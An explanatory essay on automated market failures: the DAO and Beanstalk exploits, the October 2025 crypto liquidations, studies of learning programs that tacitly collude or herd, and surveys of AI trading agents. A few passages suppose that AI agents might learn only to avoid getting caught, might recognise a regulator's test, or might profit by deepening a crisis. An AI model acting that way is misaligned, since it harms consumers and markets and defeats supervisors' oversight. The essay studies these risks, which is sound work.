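Some users rejected the fork and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, on which the theft still stood. Fortune (2016) reported their complaint that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to benefit. That September, the attacker reportedly controlled about 5 percent of Ethereum Classic's tokens, worth several million dollars. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) announced that the Ethereum Foundation, which supported the network's development, would put its resources behind the new ledger. The reversal worked only for people who accepted the new ledger,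 though most of the market soon did.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk was a lending system on Ethereum that issued a token called the Bean. It tried to keep each Bean worth one dollar through financial incentives rather than by holding a dollar in reserve for each one. People who deposited approved assets received voting rights called Stalk. Proposals normally went through a full voting period, but holders of two thirds of all Stalk could pass one after 24 hours.

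On 16 April 2022, an unknown user with a deposit of about 212,000 Beans submitted two proposals to Beanstalk. At a town hall the next day, Beanstalk's three founders said these were the first proposals that the development team had not known about beforehand. Both seemed to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine, and the founders assumed that someone had submitted the same proposal twice. They found it odd but "didn't think much of it".

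Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) dates the attack to roughly 12:24 UTC on 17 April. A little more than 24 hours after making the proposals, the attacker took out a billion-dollar flash loan and deposited enough assets to get the Stalk needed for the vote. The founders put the attacker's share of Stalk at 67 percent, while the security firm Halborn put it at 79 percent. The attacker then used those votes to pass a proposal whose code let them withdraw all the assets.

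The attacker took about $77 million. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports a larger figure, $182 million, which is close to the value of everything in the system, including Beans that soon had almost nothing backing them. Beanstalk Farms, the development team, later offered the attacker a reward for returning 90 percent of the money.

Beanstalk had something like a kill switch. The founders still had special control over the contract, and they used it after the theft that day to pause the system and remove voting altogether. If they had done this during the 24-hour notice period, they would have stopped the theft. The proposals were public throughout that period, but the founders didn't recognise the danger, so Wiener's warning about switches still applies.

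Beanstalk's 24-hour notice helped people much less than the 27-day wait at The DAO. The DAO's wait began after an obvious theft, when thousands of people had a strong reason to act. At Beanstalk, someone had to find the danger before the theft, in code that looked like a charitable gift. Even a week's notice might not have helped if everyone had made the same assumption about the second proposal.

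A better rule would have worked even if nobody was suspicious. If Beanstalk had counted only Stalk that people held before the proposal, a loan taken out a day later would have supplied no votes. Alternatively, the contract could have waited a day between passing a proposal and carrying it out. The borrowed votes would still have won, but the founders would have seen an unknown account take over the system and been much less likely to mistake that for a donation. At the town hall, the founders said the voting system needed protection against flash loans.

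The founders also disagreed with Omniscia, which had audited the code, about who was responsible. By their account, Omniscia said the attacker had used assets that Beanstalk approved after the audit, and they replied that the fast vote had been there from the start. Both facts could have mattered, because the voting rule had become more dangerous without anyone changing it. The founders said that Beanstalk's assets in liquidity pools, the shared funds that let users trade its tokens, had increased dramatically over the previous week, which made it possible to acquire so much Stalk.

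### The liquidations of 10 and 11 October 2025

Three years later, the danger came from ordinary trading. Many cryptocurrency traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset but never expire. These contracts let traders bet much more money than they put down. If a trader puts down $1,000 to control $10,000 worth of bitcoin, a 10 percent fall in the price would wipe out her money. To protect itself, the exchange uses a program that closes her position earlier, perhaps after a 9 percent fall, without asking her. This is called liquidation.

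Closing her position means selling, which can push the price down to the level where the program must close the next trader's position. The spiral resembles portfolio insurance in 1987, but these traders have even less choice about selling, because they gave the exchange that decision when they borrowed. According to *Autodeleveraging* (2025), exchanges run by companies usually carry out liquidations themselves, while decentralised exchanges usually leave them to outside traders.

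If the price falls too fast, the sale raises too little to cover what the trader owes. An exchange keeps an insurance fund for such losses. When the fund runs out, the exchange turns to auto-deleveraging, which cuts the positions of traders on the winning side and uses their gains to cover the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) stresses that these traders may be solvent. For example, an investor might own $1 million of ether and hold an equally large bet on a fall in its price, so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. If the exchange closes the bet halfway through a crash, she still owns the ether but has nothing to offset her losses as it keeps falling.

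On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened large new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions, the most ever in a single day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). They closed $3.21 billion of this at 21:15 UTC alone, according to CoinGecko, and liquidated at least 1.6 million accounts, according to *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a note by the law firm SKrypto. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. If all the traders had borrowed in the same proportion as the trader with $1,000, their own money at stake would have been about $1.9 billion.

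*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange, liquidated $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, which left a shortfall of $304.5 million. Its auto-deleveraging rule then took $704.6 million from traders on the winning side, more than twice the shortfall. This kept the exchange solvent but cost those traders more than necessary.

Nobody could have reviewed those liquidations one by one in 12 minutes. Traders watching the market might have added money or closed their positions, but those who were asleep could not. An individual exchange could have paused, but no authority could pause every exchange at once, and an exchange that paused alone would have trapped its customers while prices kept moving elsewhere. The partial pauses of 2010 and 2015 caused similar trouble for traders in connected markets.

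When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled a day's trades, but *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that an exchange whose users hold their own assets often can't wait for officials to recover money later, because a trader who owes more than her deposit can simply leave. Such an exchange therefore needs a rule that covers the shortfall at once. The people who choose that rule still have months to test it, so human judgement belongs in designing it. *Slippage-at-Risk* claims that the thin order books behind the losses were visible before the crash, though the paper promotes its own measure of this risk and was written after the crash. If the claim is right, exchanges could have demanded larger deposits in advance.

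The exchanges disagree about the cause. DL News reported that Star Xu, the head of OKX, blamed a promotion by Binance, the largest exchange. Binance had offered a yield of 12 percent a year on USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar. Xu argued that this encouraged people to borrow against USDe and use the money to buy more. For example, if an exchange lends 80 cents per dollar of USDe, someone who starts with $100 and repeats this many times can end up with nearly $500 of USDe and $400 of debt. The price of USDe on Binance fell to 65 cents. At that price, those tokens would be worth about $325, too little to repay the debt.

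Binance and the founder of the company behind USDe replied that the token lost its peg only after bitcoin reached its low, according to BeInCrypto's *OKX CEO* (2026). If that timing is right, the lost peg can't have caused bitcoin's initial fall. It could still have ruined people who had borrowed against USDe, and Binance acknowledged that some liquidations happened because USDe and two other tokens lost their pegs. ForkLog also reports allegations that attackers bet on a fall minutes before Trump's message, but says analysts dismissed the theory of a coordinated attack.

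Statistical evidence has not settled the argument. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven cryptocurrency crashes. Prices gradually became less stable before five of them, but not before the October 2025 crash, which would fit a sudden shock from the tariff news. According to the paper, classifying the crash this way does not establish its cause. Another crash, in April 2025, also followed tariff news, but prices had gradually become less stable before it.

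Money could reverse some of the harm. On 13 October, Binance reported $283 million in compensation, and Bloomberg Government later reported that Binance had offered around $600 million. Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusation that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched".

Outside researchers can't easily check such claims. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance has stopped publishing its records of individual liquidations, so the study had to infer forced sales from their effects on trading. After the Flash Crash, regulators could reconstruct events from the exchange's trading records. In October 2025, the programs closed positions within minutes, but more than three months later the head of OKX and the former head of Binance were still publicly disputing the cause.

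## Trading and pricing programs that learn, 2020 to 2026

In each of these episodes, a person had written the rule that went wrong, such as selling 9 percent of recent volume or counting borrowed votes. Economists have also studied programs that learn their own rules by trial and error. In simulated markets, such programs have kept prices high without any agreement, pushed share prices away from their true value, and pulled money out of a sound investment fund. There is much less evidence from real markets.

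### Learning to keep prices high

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions without being told which is right, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to favour the actions with the highest rewards.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets a high or a low price every morning. The table shows their daily profits.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
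|---|---|---|
| **A charges the high price** | A earns $100, B earns $100 | A earns $20, B earns $130 |
| **A charges the low price** | A earns $130, B earns $20 | A earns $60, B earns $60 |

On any single day, each station earns more with the low price, whatever the other does. If both think only about that day, they both charge the low price and earn $60 each. The owners could earn $100 each by agreeing to charge the high price, but that would be illegal in most countries. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an agreement.

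Most of these studies use a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of what each action is worth in each situation. If a station's program remembers only yesterday's two prices, there are four possible situations and two prices to choose from, so its table has eight entries. It usually picks the price with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random in case the other has become better. It does this less often as time goes on. Each day it updates the entry it has just used:

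new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow).

Here the learning rate α sets how much weight the program gives to new experience, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives to the future. If α is 0.1 and δ is 0, a program that expected $60 and earned $130 raises its estimate to $67.

Collusion becomes possible when the programs give weight to future profits. Suppose both follow the rule "charge the high price unless our prices differed yesterday". If A cuts its price for one day, it earns $130 instead of $100. The next day both charge the low price and earn $60 each, and the day after that they return to the high price. A therefore makes $190 over the first two days instead of $200. If A charged the low price every day, B would alternate between high and low, and A would average only $95 a day. The rule keeps prices high by making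 these price cuts unprofitable, and it is one of only 16 rules available to a program that remembers just yesterday's prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would find rules like this. They had Q-learning programs that couldn't communicate repeatedly set prices against each other in a standard model of competition between a few firms. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, its rival cut too, and after a limited period of low prices both gradually returned to the higher level. The researchers got similar results when they varied costs, demand, the number of firms and the amount of uncertainty.

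The response to a price cut is the most informative result. Prices might also stay high because the programs had failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable, but there would then be no particular reason for a rival to respond to a cut and later return to the high price.

Such programs typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and the usual objection is that this takes too long. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need almost 1,400 years for 500,000 rounds. A trading program that made one decision a second would need less than six days, so the objection is much weaker for financial markets. A shop could train its program in a simulation, but it would have to guess how its rivals behave. Language models may not need such long training, because they already contain much knowledge about pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish,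 Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on these models also learned to collude.

Another objection is that simulated rivals usually learn in the same way, whereas competing firms rarely use the same program. Different programs might never settle on compatible rules.

It is also unclear how much these results have to do with AI. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, excluded papers that merely use learning programs to simulate collusion. People might be able to follow the same strategies, so a simulation may show that a market is easy to rig, whoever sets the prices. The review also classed some arguments in the papers it included as informal reasoning.

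### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price records but no list of which stations used the software, so they treated a station as an adopter if it suddenly began to change prices more often or respond to rivals faster.

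Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9 percent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted it but did not change if only one did. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent increase would add about €1.10 to the price of 50 litres.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station judge demand or cut costs, because a station would then benefit whether or not its rival used it. The rise also began only about a year after both stations adopted the software, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

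However, the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from how the stations behaved, and could not see how the software worked. It may not have learned to punish price cuts. A simple program that matches every cut within minutes also makes cutting pointless, because few drivers have time to switch stations. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but weaker evidence that the programs taught themselves to collude.

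### Speculators who hold back

In financial markets, traders can collude by trading less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied speculators who learn something about an asset's value before the rest of the market does. They have to trade carefully, because their orders move the price and reveal what they know.

Suppose a share trades at $50.00 and two speculators have learned that it is worth $50.12. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by a cent, and for simplicity they both pay the final price. If each tries to earn as much as possible that day, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises to $50.08, and they make 4 cents a share, or $160 each.

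If both bought only 3,000 shares, the price would stop at $50.06 and they would make $180 each. But if one stuck to 3,000, the other could buy 4,500 and make $202.50, so each is tempted to cheat, like the owners of the petrol stations. Their restraint also leaves the price 6 cents below the true value instead of 4, so, in Hayek's terms, less of what the speculators know reaches everyone else.

Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which Q-learning programs acted as the speculators. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who did not react to the news, and noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs earned more than speculators competing with one another would when there was very little noise trading or a great deal of it, but not at levels in between.

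When there is little noise, a speculator can tell from the price that a rival has cheated. In the example, the cheater's extra purchases would take the price to $50.075, and his rival would know that something was wrong. The programs learned that if one of them pushed the price past a certain threshold, the others would trade aggressively afterwards, and it would lose more than it had gained by cheating. This is much like the petrol stations' rule, except that the programs respond to the market price rather than to each other's orders.

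Such threats can't work when there is a lot of noise. If random orders often move the price by 10 cents, nobody will notice another 1.5 cents. The programs still hold back, but they do so because of a mistake. Suppose noise traders push the price up by 10 cents while both speculators are buying. If the speculators bought 4,000 shares each, they would pay $50.18 and lose $240 apiece. If they bought 3,000 each, they would pay $50.16 and lose only $120. A program that suffers a few large losses may stop trading aggressively, and then it never collects the data that would show the losses were bad luck. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity" and collusion through threats "artificial intelligence".

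In both cases, the simulated market had lower liquidity and less informative prices. The distinction still matters for predicting what better programs would do. A program that learned more accurately from bad luck should stop making the mistake, but it might also become better at sustaining threats, so better technology would not necessarily restore competition.

Goldstein argues that these experiments are a better guide to the real world than laboratory experiments on people. People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, whereas the programs can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. This is a fair point about the programs, but the main doubt is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. Real traders come and go, use different methods and react to events that no model includes. A program trained against a few unchanging copies of itself might learn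 quite different behavior if it traded with real traders.

### Programs that plan ahead

The programs in that study learned mainly by reacting to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also studied programs that plan, anticipating how today's trades will change the situation they face later. Their paper *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* adds investors who chase trends, buying because a price has risen and selling because it has fallen. It also includes arbitrageurs who want to bet against a mistaken price but can't do so on a large enough scale.

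Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $50 to $51. The speculators hear it first and keep buying even after the price reaches $51. Trend-chasers see the price rising and buy too, which takes it to $53. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to $51. The news was true, but anyone who bought at $53 has lost $2 a share.

A single speculator may be too small to do this alone, and each member of a group has a reason to sell before the others. People would normally need to agree on a plan, but in the simulations the planning programs learned to buy together and sell together without communicating. Goldstein reports that what kept them coordinated partly resembled the threats in the earlier study. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), published on 13 October by the business school where Dou and Goldstein work, brought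 the research to a wider audience.

This is more worrying than the speculators' restraint, because it makes prices more volatile as well as less accurate. In 1987, the portfolio insurers helped drive prices down while trying to protect themselves. The planning programs profit from the rise and fall in prices, so better risk controls at the firms that own them would not necessarily stop them.

The result depends on there being enough trend-chasers who don't learn from their losses. Many investors who kept losing this way would presumably run out of money or change their strategy. Arbitrageurs with more capital would also make the scheme less profitable. Goldstein still described both studies as working papers in 2026.

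### A run on a sound fund

Learning programs can also coordinate on something that harms their own owners. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, May 2026), published in a European Central Bank (ECB) bulletin, describes simulated investors who can withdraw from a mutual fund. Only one of the four researchers works at the ECB. The danger resembles that of a bank run, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay the people who leave, and those who stay bear the cost.

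The full paper, *Ex Machina* (2026), describes a fund with 50 investors who hold one share each, 30 of whom can choose to leave. Each investor who leaves gets $1, but the fund must sell $1.25 worth of assets to make that payment. The fund's remaining investments then either double in value or become worthless, and the investors who stayed share whatever those investments are worth.

Suppose the investments have an 80 percent chance of success. If nobody leaves, those who stay get $1.60 on average. Even if the other 29 all leave, an investor who stays gets about $1.05 on average, more than the $1 from leaving. So staying is the better choice whatever the others do, at least for someone who cares only about the average payoff.

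The Q-learning programs at first learned to stay, but with the standard learning rate they all eventually left. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

The updating rule explains why. Suppose a program correctly values staying at $1.60 and has a learning rate of 0.1. Each time the investments fail, it receives nothing and cuts its estimate by a tenth. After five failures in a row, the estimate is about 94 cents, and leaving for a certain $1 looks better. The chance of five failures in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but the researchers trained the programs for 500,000 rounds. A program that has switched to leaving rarely tries staying again, so its estimate stays too low. Its withdrawals also make staying less rewarding for the other programs, which become more likely to switch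 too.

The colluding programs made money for their owners at other people's expense, but here every owner who leaves gets $1 and gives up an average of $1.60. Anand and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" outcome. Each program follows its instructions to seek high returns, and no outsider gains from the error.

Anand and colleagues varied the set-up to see what the result depended on. When a failed investment returned 75 cents instead of nothing, with the same average return, the programs no longer left when staying was clearly better. Programs that gave less weight to new experience began to leave later, and the slowest had hardly begun by the end of training. The researchers think slow learning only postpones the problem. Continued experimenting would correct the programs' estimates, but the researchers consider it unrealistic because experimenting costs money.

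In a version of the simulation where investments never failed outright, giving each program slightly different information about the fund was also enough to stop them from all leaving together. Real investors differ far more than these programs did, so the simulation may exaggerate the danger. But when investments could fail and the information was precise, the programs still tended to leave almost regardless of the fund's prospects.

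The same paper tested investors run by a large language model, which reasoned about the choice instead of learning from repeated losses. They did not leave when the fund's prospects were strong. When the best choice depended on what the others would do, copies with identical instructions made different guesses and so acted differently. (Other studies have found that language models can herd, with many taking the same side.)

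Anand and colleagues recommend trading halts and similar safeguards. A halt would prevent some immediate damage, but it might work less well here than in the Flash Crash, when buyers came back during a five-second pause. A pause will not change the estimates of a program that has learned to leave. Someone would have to retrain or replace the program during the pause, and would first need to know that the program, not the fund, was at fault.

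### Hall's two imaginary traders

Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, had raised similar worries two years earlier. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* on 7 May 2024, Hall (2024) described "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose trading strategies and carry them out. He presented this as a thought experiment and said he did not see these dangers in the market at the time.

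One of his imaginary agents, Val, estimates what assets are worth and trades when the price is wrong. If Val does this better than people, investors move their money to Val and its competitors, and human traders leave. Prices become more accurate in normal times. But firms may settle on the same best design and train it on the same data, so their agents fail together when conditions change.

Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel Prize winners among its founders, which almost collapsed in 1998. He also cited image-recognition programs that confidently mistake a panda for a gibbon after a tiny change to the picture. A small change in market prices might similarly turn a "buy" into a "strong sell", and a supervisor would have trouble telling whether Val had made an error or found something important.

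Hall's other agent, Flo, studies what other traders are about to do. Hall cited an earlier version of the research by Dou, Goldstein and Ji as evidence that an agent like Flo could learn to collude. Flo might also learn that it makes the most money when markets are unstable, and that it can therefore profit by making a shock worse. This tendency might appear only in a crisis. Hall's point is that Flo's owner asks it for profit while the public needs a stable market, and that these two goals can coincide for years before they conflict. Wiener's bottle factory also pursued a goal that became harmful, but the person it harmed was its owner.

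The later simulations of planning programs give Flo some support, because those programs learned to exaggerate price movements for profit. But they exploited ordinary good or bad news, and the research does not show that a program would wait for a crisis and then deepen it. Support for Val is weaker. Hall admitted that AI traders could be as diverse as human ones, and thought they might make markets more resilient at first.

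Hall proposed limits on losses, human oversight with a kill switch, and tests in which several agents trade with each other. He also suggested training agents on the regulators' rulebook, then testing whether they had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. A kill switch would work better for Val than for Flo, because Val's failure would probably show up as large losses for its owner, while Flo would be making money.

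Few firms seem to have used such agents by then. Hall cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among them, but it mostly meant simple statistical methods applied to data such as recent price trends and the size of the order book. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising. According to the ECB bulletin, algorithms based on machine learning do 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other large markets. But "machine learning" can include those simple methods, so the figure is little help in estimating how many programs resemble Val or Flo.

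More recent evidence also suggests limited use. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, ECB president Christine Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5 percent of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The share could be higher among faster or more secretive traders. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't look for these effects directly in market records.

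### Collusion without an agreement

Speed matters less to this kind of harm than it did in the Flash Crash. Two petrol stations that changed their prices once a day could still keep them too high for years. Fast trading mainly shortens the time that programs need to learn. As with the invented bond-market firm, the timing test helps little, because nothing would set off an alarm. The customers who pay the higher prices cannot switch off the program. Its owner could do so at any moment but has no reason to, because profits are better than expected.

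The law may not help them much either. Goldstein says regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, because they thought people would find it hard to collude without them. This rule protects innocent firms, such as two shopkeepers who charge the same price because they buy from the same wholesaler. But learning programs may be able to collude without exchanging messages, and their owners may not know. Goldstein argues that regulators may have to change their approach.

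The law can still apply to firms that coordinate through shared software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords had given it confidential data. Hall also stressed that managers are responsible for what their trading algorithms do, including any market abuse. The law is hardest to apply when separate firms' programs learn independently from public prices and the firms' managers have taken reasonable care.

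Punishing high prices as such would be difficult, because nobody can observe what the competitive price would have been. A regulator might do better to run copies of two firms' pricing programs in a simulated market, force one to cut its price, and watch whether the other responds with a temporary price war, as in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues. This test wouldn't work on human managers, who can't be copied. But a program may behave differently against its real rivals than in a simplified market, and firms keep retraining their programs. A more capable agent might also recognise the test, and Hall's worry about merely avoiding getting caught would then apply.

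## Language-model agents in markets, and the supervisors' response, 2023 to 2026

The programs that learned to collude or to withdraw from a sound fund had no information except prices and profits. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on a vast amount of text and can analyze a company's accounts or a central bank's statement to estimate how they might affect a share price. Finance researchers began testing this ability on news headlines in 2023. By late 2026 many financial firms used agents built on language models, but few let them trade.

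### What a language model adds

An older trading program, like the one that sold 9 percent of recent volume in 2010, applies a fixed rule to numbers. An agent built on a language model receives its goal in words and works out a plan. It can use other programs, called tools, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or a broker's order system, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

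Suppose a retailer publishes a 60-page report. A simple program can react to the profit figure. An agent can also notice that the company has changed how it values unsold stock, recalculate the profit by the old method, check whether rivals made the same change and prepare an order. A good analyst could do this for one company in an hour or two. Copies of the agent could read 500 such reports at once, at any hour.

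The agent needs seconds or minutes for this, so older programs are still faster. But the agent could adjust a fast program's settings, for example by widening a market-making program's spread before an announcement. It would then revise the settings every few minutes while the program traded thousands of times, much like the slow and fast levels of command that Boyd described. A person supervising the agent would be two steps away from the orders.

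### Following the crowd

In Boyd's terms, a language model mainly helps with observation and orientation, so it matters how well the model interprets events. Herding is a common human failing, in which traders follow others instead of using what they know themselves. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), by two Federal Reserve economists, tested language models for herding by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

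In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. The traders take turns buying one share, selling one or doing nothing, and everyone sees the earlier trades. After each trade, the price moves to the share's average value given the trades so far.

The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, it rises to 70, because a buyer probably had a good hint. If the next trader has a bad hint, the two hints cancel out, so she values the share at 50 and should sell at 70. In this version of the experiment, it always pays to act on your own hint.

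In another version, the chance of any news is only 15 percent, and without news, traders buy and sell at random. The market maker therefore reacts cautiously, and two purchases in a row raise the price only to about 58. A trader with a hint knows that there is news, so she infers that the two buyers very probably had good hints. Even if her own hint is bad, she expects the share to be worth about 69, so she should ignore her hint and buy, which economists call optimal herding.

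The language models acted on their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They ignored their hints and relied on the trading history in at most 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. When the models did so, they usually bet against the crowd.

These figures average four models that behaved quite differently. In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 followed their hints in the vast majority of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro more often acted on one kind of hint and did nothing when given the other.

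The models would have made more money by relying less on their hints. Hansen and Lee therefore ran another test in which the instructions told the models when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in some of those cases, but still less than would have been most profitable. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so the main results may understate how much such agents would herd in practice.

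In another test, the models' good judgement depended on the colours of the hints. The original hints were white for good and blue for bad, and changing them to green for good and red for bad made little difference. But when red meant good and green meant bad, the models gave very few rational answers, even though the instructions explained the colours. They had apparently learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing and kept applying it.

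Newer models may well handle the swapped colours better. Their training data may also include descriptions of the original experiment, which Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, so a good result could partly reflect memorization. A larger problem for applying the results to real markets is that the experiment gave traders separate hints, so if one trader's hint was wrong, the next trader's might be right. Agents at different firms will often use the same news, and some will use the same model to interpret it, so they may make the same mistakes.

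### Bubbles and trading contests

Hansen and Lee also discuss an experiment by Henning and colleagues (2025), in which language models traded a share knowing its expected dividends and the interest rate on cash. Suppose the share pays 70 cents a year on average and cash earns 5 percent. Since $14 in cash also earns 70 cents, the share is worth about $14 if we ignore risk. People in experiments like this often bid the price far above the share's value before it crashes, but the language models kept the price close to that value.

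This is mildly encouraging, but real bubbles tend to form around companies whose future dividends nobody knows. Neither an investor nor a language model can check the share price of a young technology company by dividing 70 cents by 5 percent.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models traded through an order book. He gave them different roles, including value investor, trend-follower and market maker. The models kept to their roles, and bubbles appeared. A model that can calculate what a share is worth will still buy it because its price is rising if its owner tells it to follow trends, so the instructions may matter as much as the model.

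Contests with real money have produced more publicity than evidence about how well language models trade. In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures on Hyperliquid for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained more than 20 percent. Four of the six models lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than half its stake. The models could trade with borrowed money, so one or two lucky bets could have decided the ranking. Still, the contest showed how easily someone without a bank or a trading floor can connect a language model to a live market.

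### One model, a hundred traders

Agents that share a model can cause trouble even if none of them follows another. Suppose 100 agents each place a buy or sell order with a standard deviation, or typical size, of one unit. If the orders are independent, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the combined order has a standard deviation of only 10 units.

Now suppose the agents use the same model and read the same news, so their orders are correlated. Correlation here runs from 0, for unrelated orders, to 1, for identical ones. For *N* agents whose orders all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, the combined standard deviation is

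√(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)).

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, this is the square root of 100 × 30.7, or about 55 units.

| Correlation between any two agents | Combined standard deviation of 100 orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Suppose the rest of the market can absorb 30 units in either direction before the price moves far. If the combined orders follow a bell curve, independent agents will exceed that limit in about one round of trading in 370. Agents whose orders have a correlation of 0.3 will exceed it in about three rounds in five.

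Adding agents would not dilute the effect of correlation. Going from 100 to 1,000 agents raises the standard deviation from 10 to 32 units if the agents are independent, but from 55 to 548 units, almost tenfold, if their correlation is 0.3.

All of these agents could pass Hansen and Lee's test for herding, because each acts on its own reading of the news. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding from the problem of many firms using similar models, which they did not study. But the models they tested gave less varied answers than people did, as did the models in an earlier experiment on price forecasts, and this is some reason to expect correlated orders.

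The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure. Firms can lower it by using different data, goals and limits, and even identical copies of a model sometimes act differently, as they did in the simulated run on a fund. Correlated orders can also be justified. If a company has lost half its value, a rapid sell-off is better than a price that stays wrong for a week. The danger is greatest when a shared model makes a mistake, or when many agents need buyers at the same time, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987.

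### How many firms let agents trade

The best evidence on actual use comes from Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the FCA. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the Bank and the FCA published it on 26 October. The survey received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered the full set of questions.

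Of those 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

Trading is an even rarer use of agents. Fewer than 10 percent of firms expected agents to execute trades, even counting planned uses, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report of 13 November summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

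Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also said in a speech on 30 June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, and added that firms' use of the technology "could change quickly".

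Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their local licensed companies in July and August 2026. 香港01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 percent of respondents used AI agents and another 25 percent were running pilots. The uses included some trading-related tasks, which could range from preparing a report to placing an order. 香港01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that a broader study by a Hong Kong research centre found 13 percent of financial institutions using agents and 56 percent planning to. The results depend heavily on which firms are surveyed, and large firms seem to be ahead in adopting agents.

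These surveys rely on what firms report about themselves, and they count firms instead of trades. One large firm with an autonomous agent could matter more to a market than 50 small firms without one. In the British survey, ten respondents accounted for 43 percent of all the AI systems reported and 62 percent of those that firms considered most important.

The term "decision support" can also hide how much a firm delegates to an agent. Suppose an agent recommends 300 trades a day and a trader approves 299 of them, thinking about each for a few seconds. The firm can truthfully say that a person makes every decision, but if the trader has stopped checking the recommendations, he is in control in name only, as Johnson feared military commanders would be.

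The surveys also leave out people who trade for themselves, including on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Many social media posts claim that a bot turned a small sum into a fortune on these markets. Some prediction markets record trades on a public blockchain, so an outsider can confirm that an account made money, but not whether a language model, a simple arbitrage program or a person chose the bets. If 1,000 bots each made ten even-odds bets at random, about one would win all ten, and its owner would be the most likely to post about it. Such posts are therefore poor evidence of how well language models trade or how many people use them to trade.

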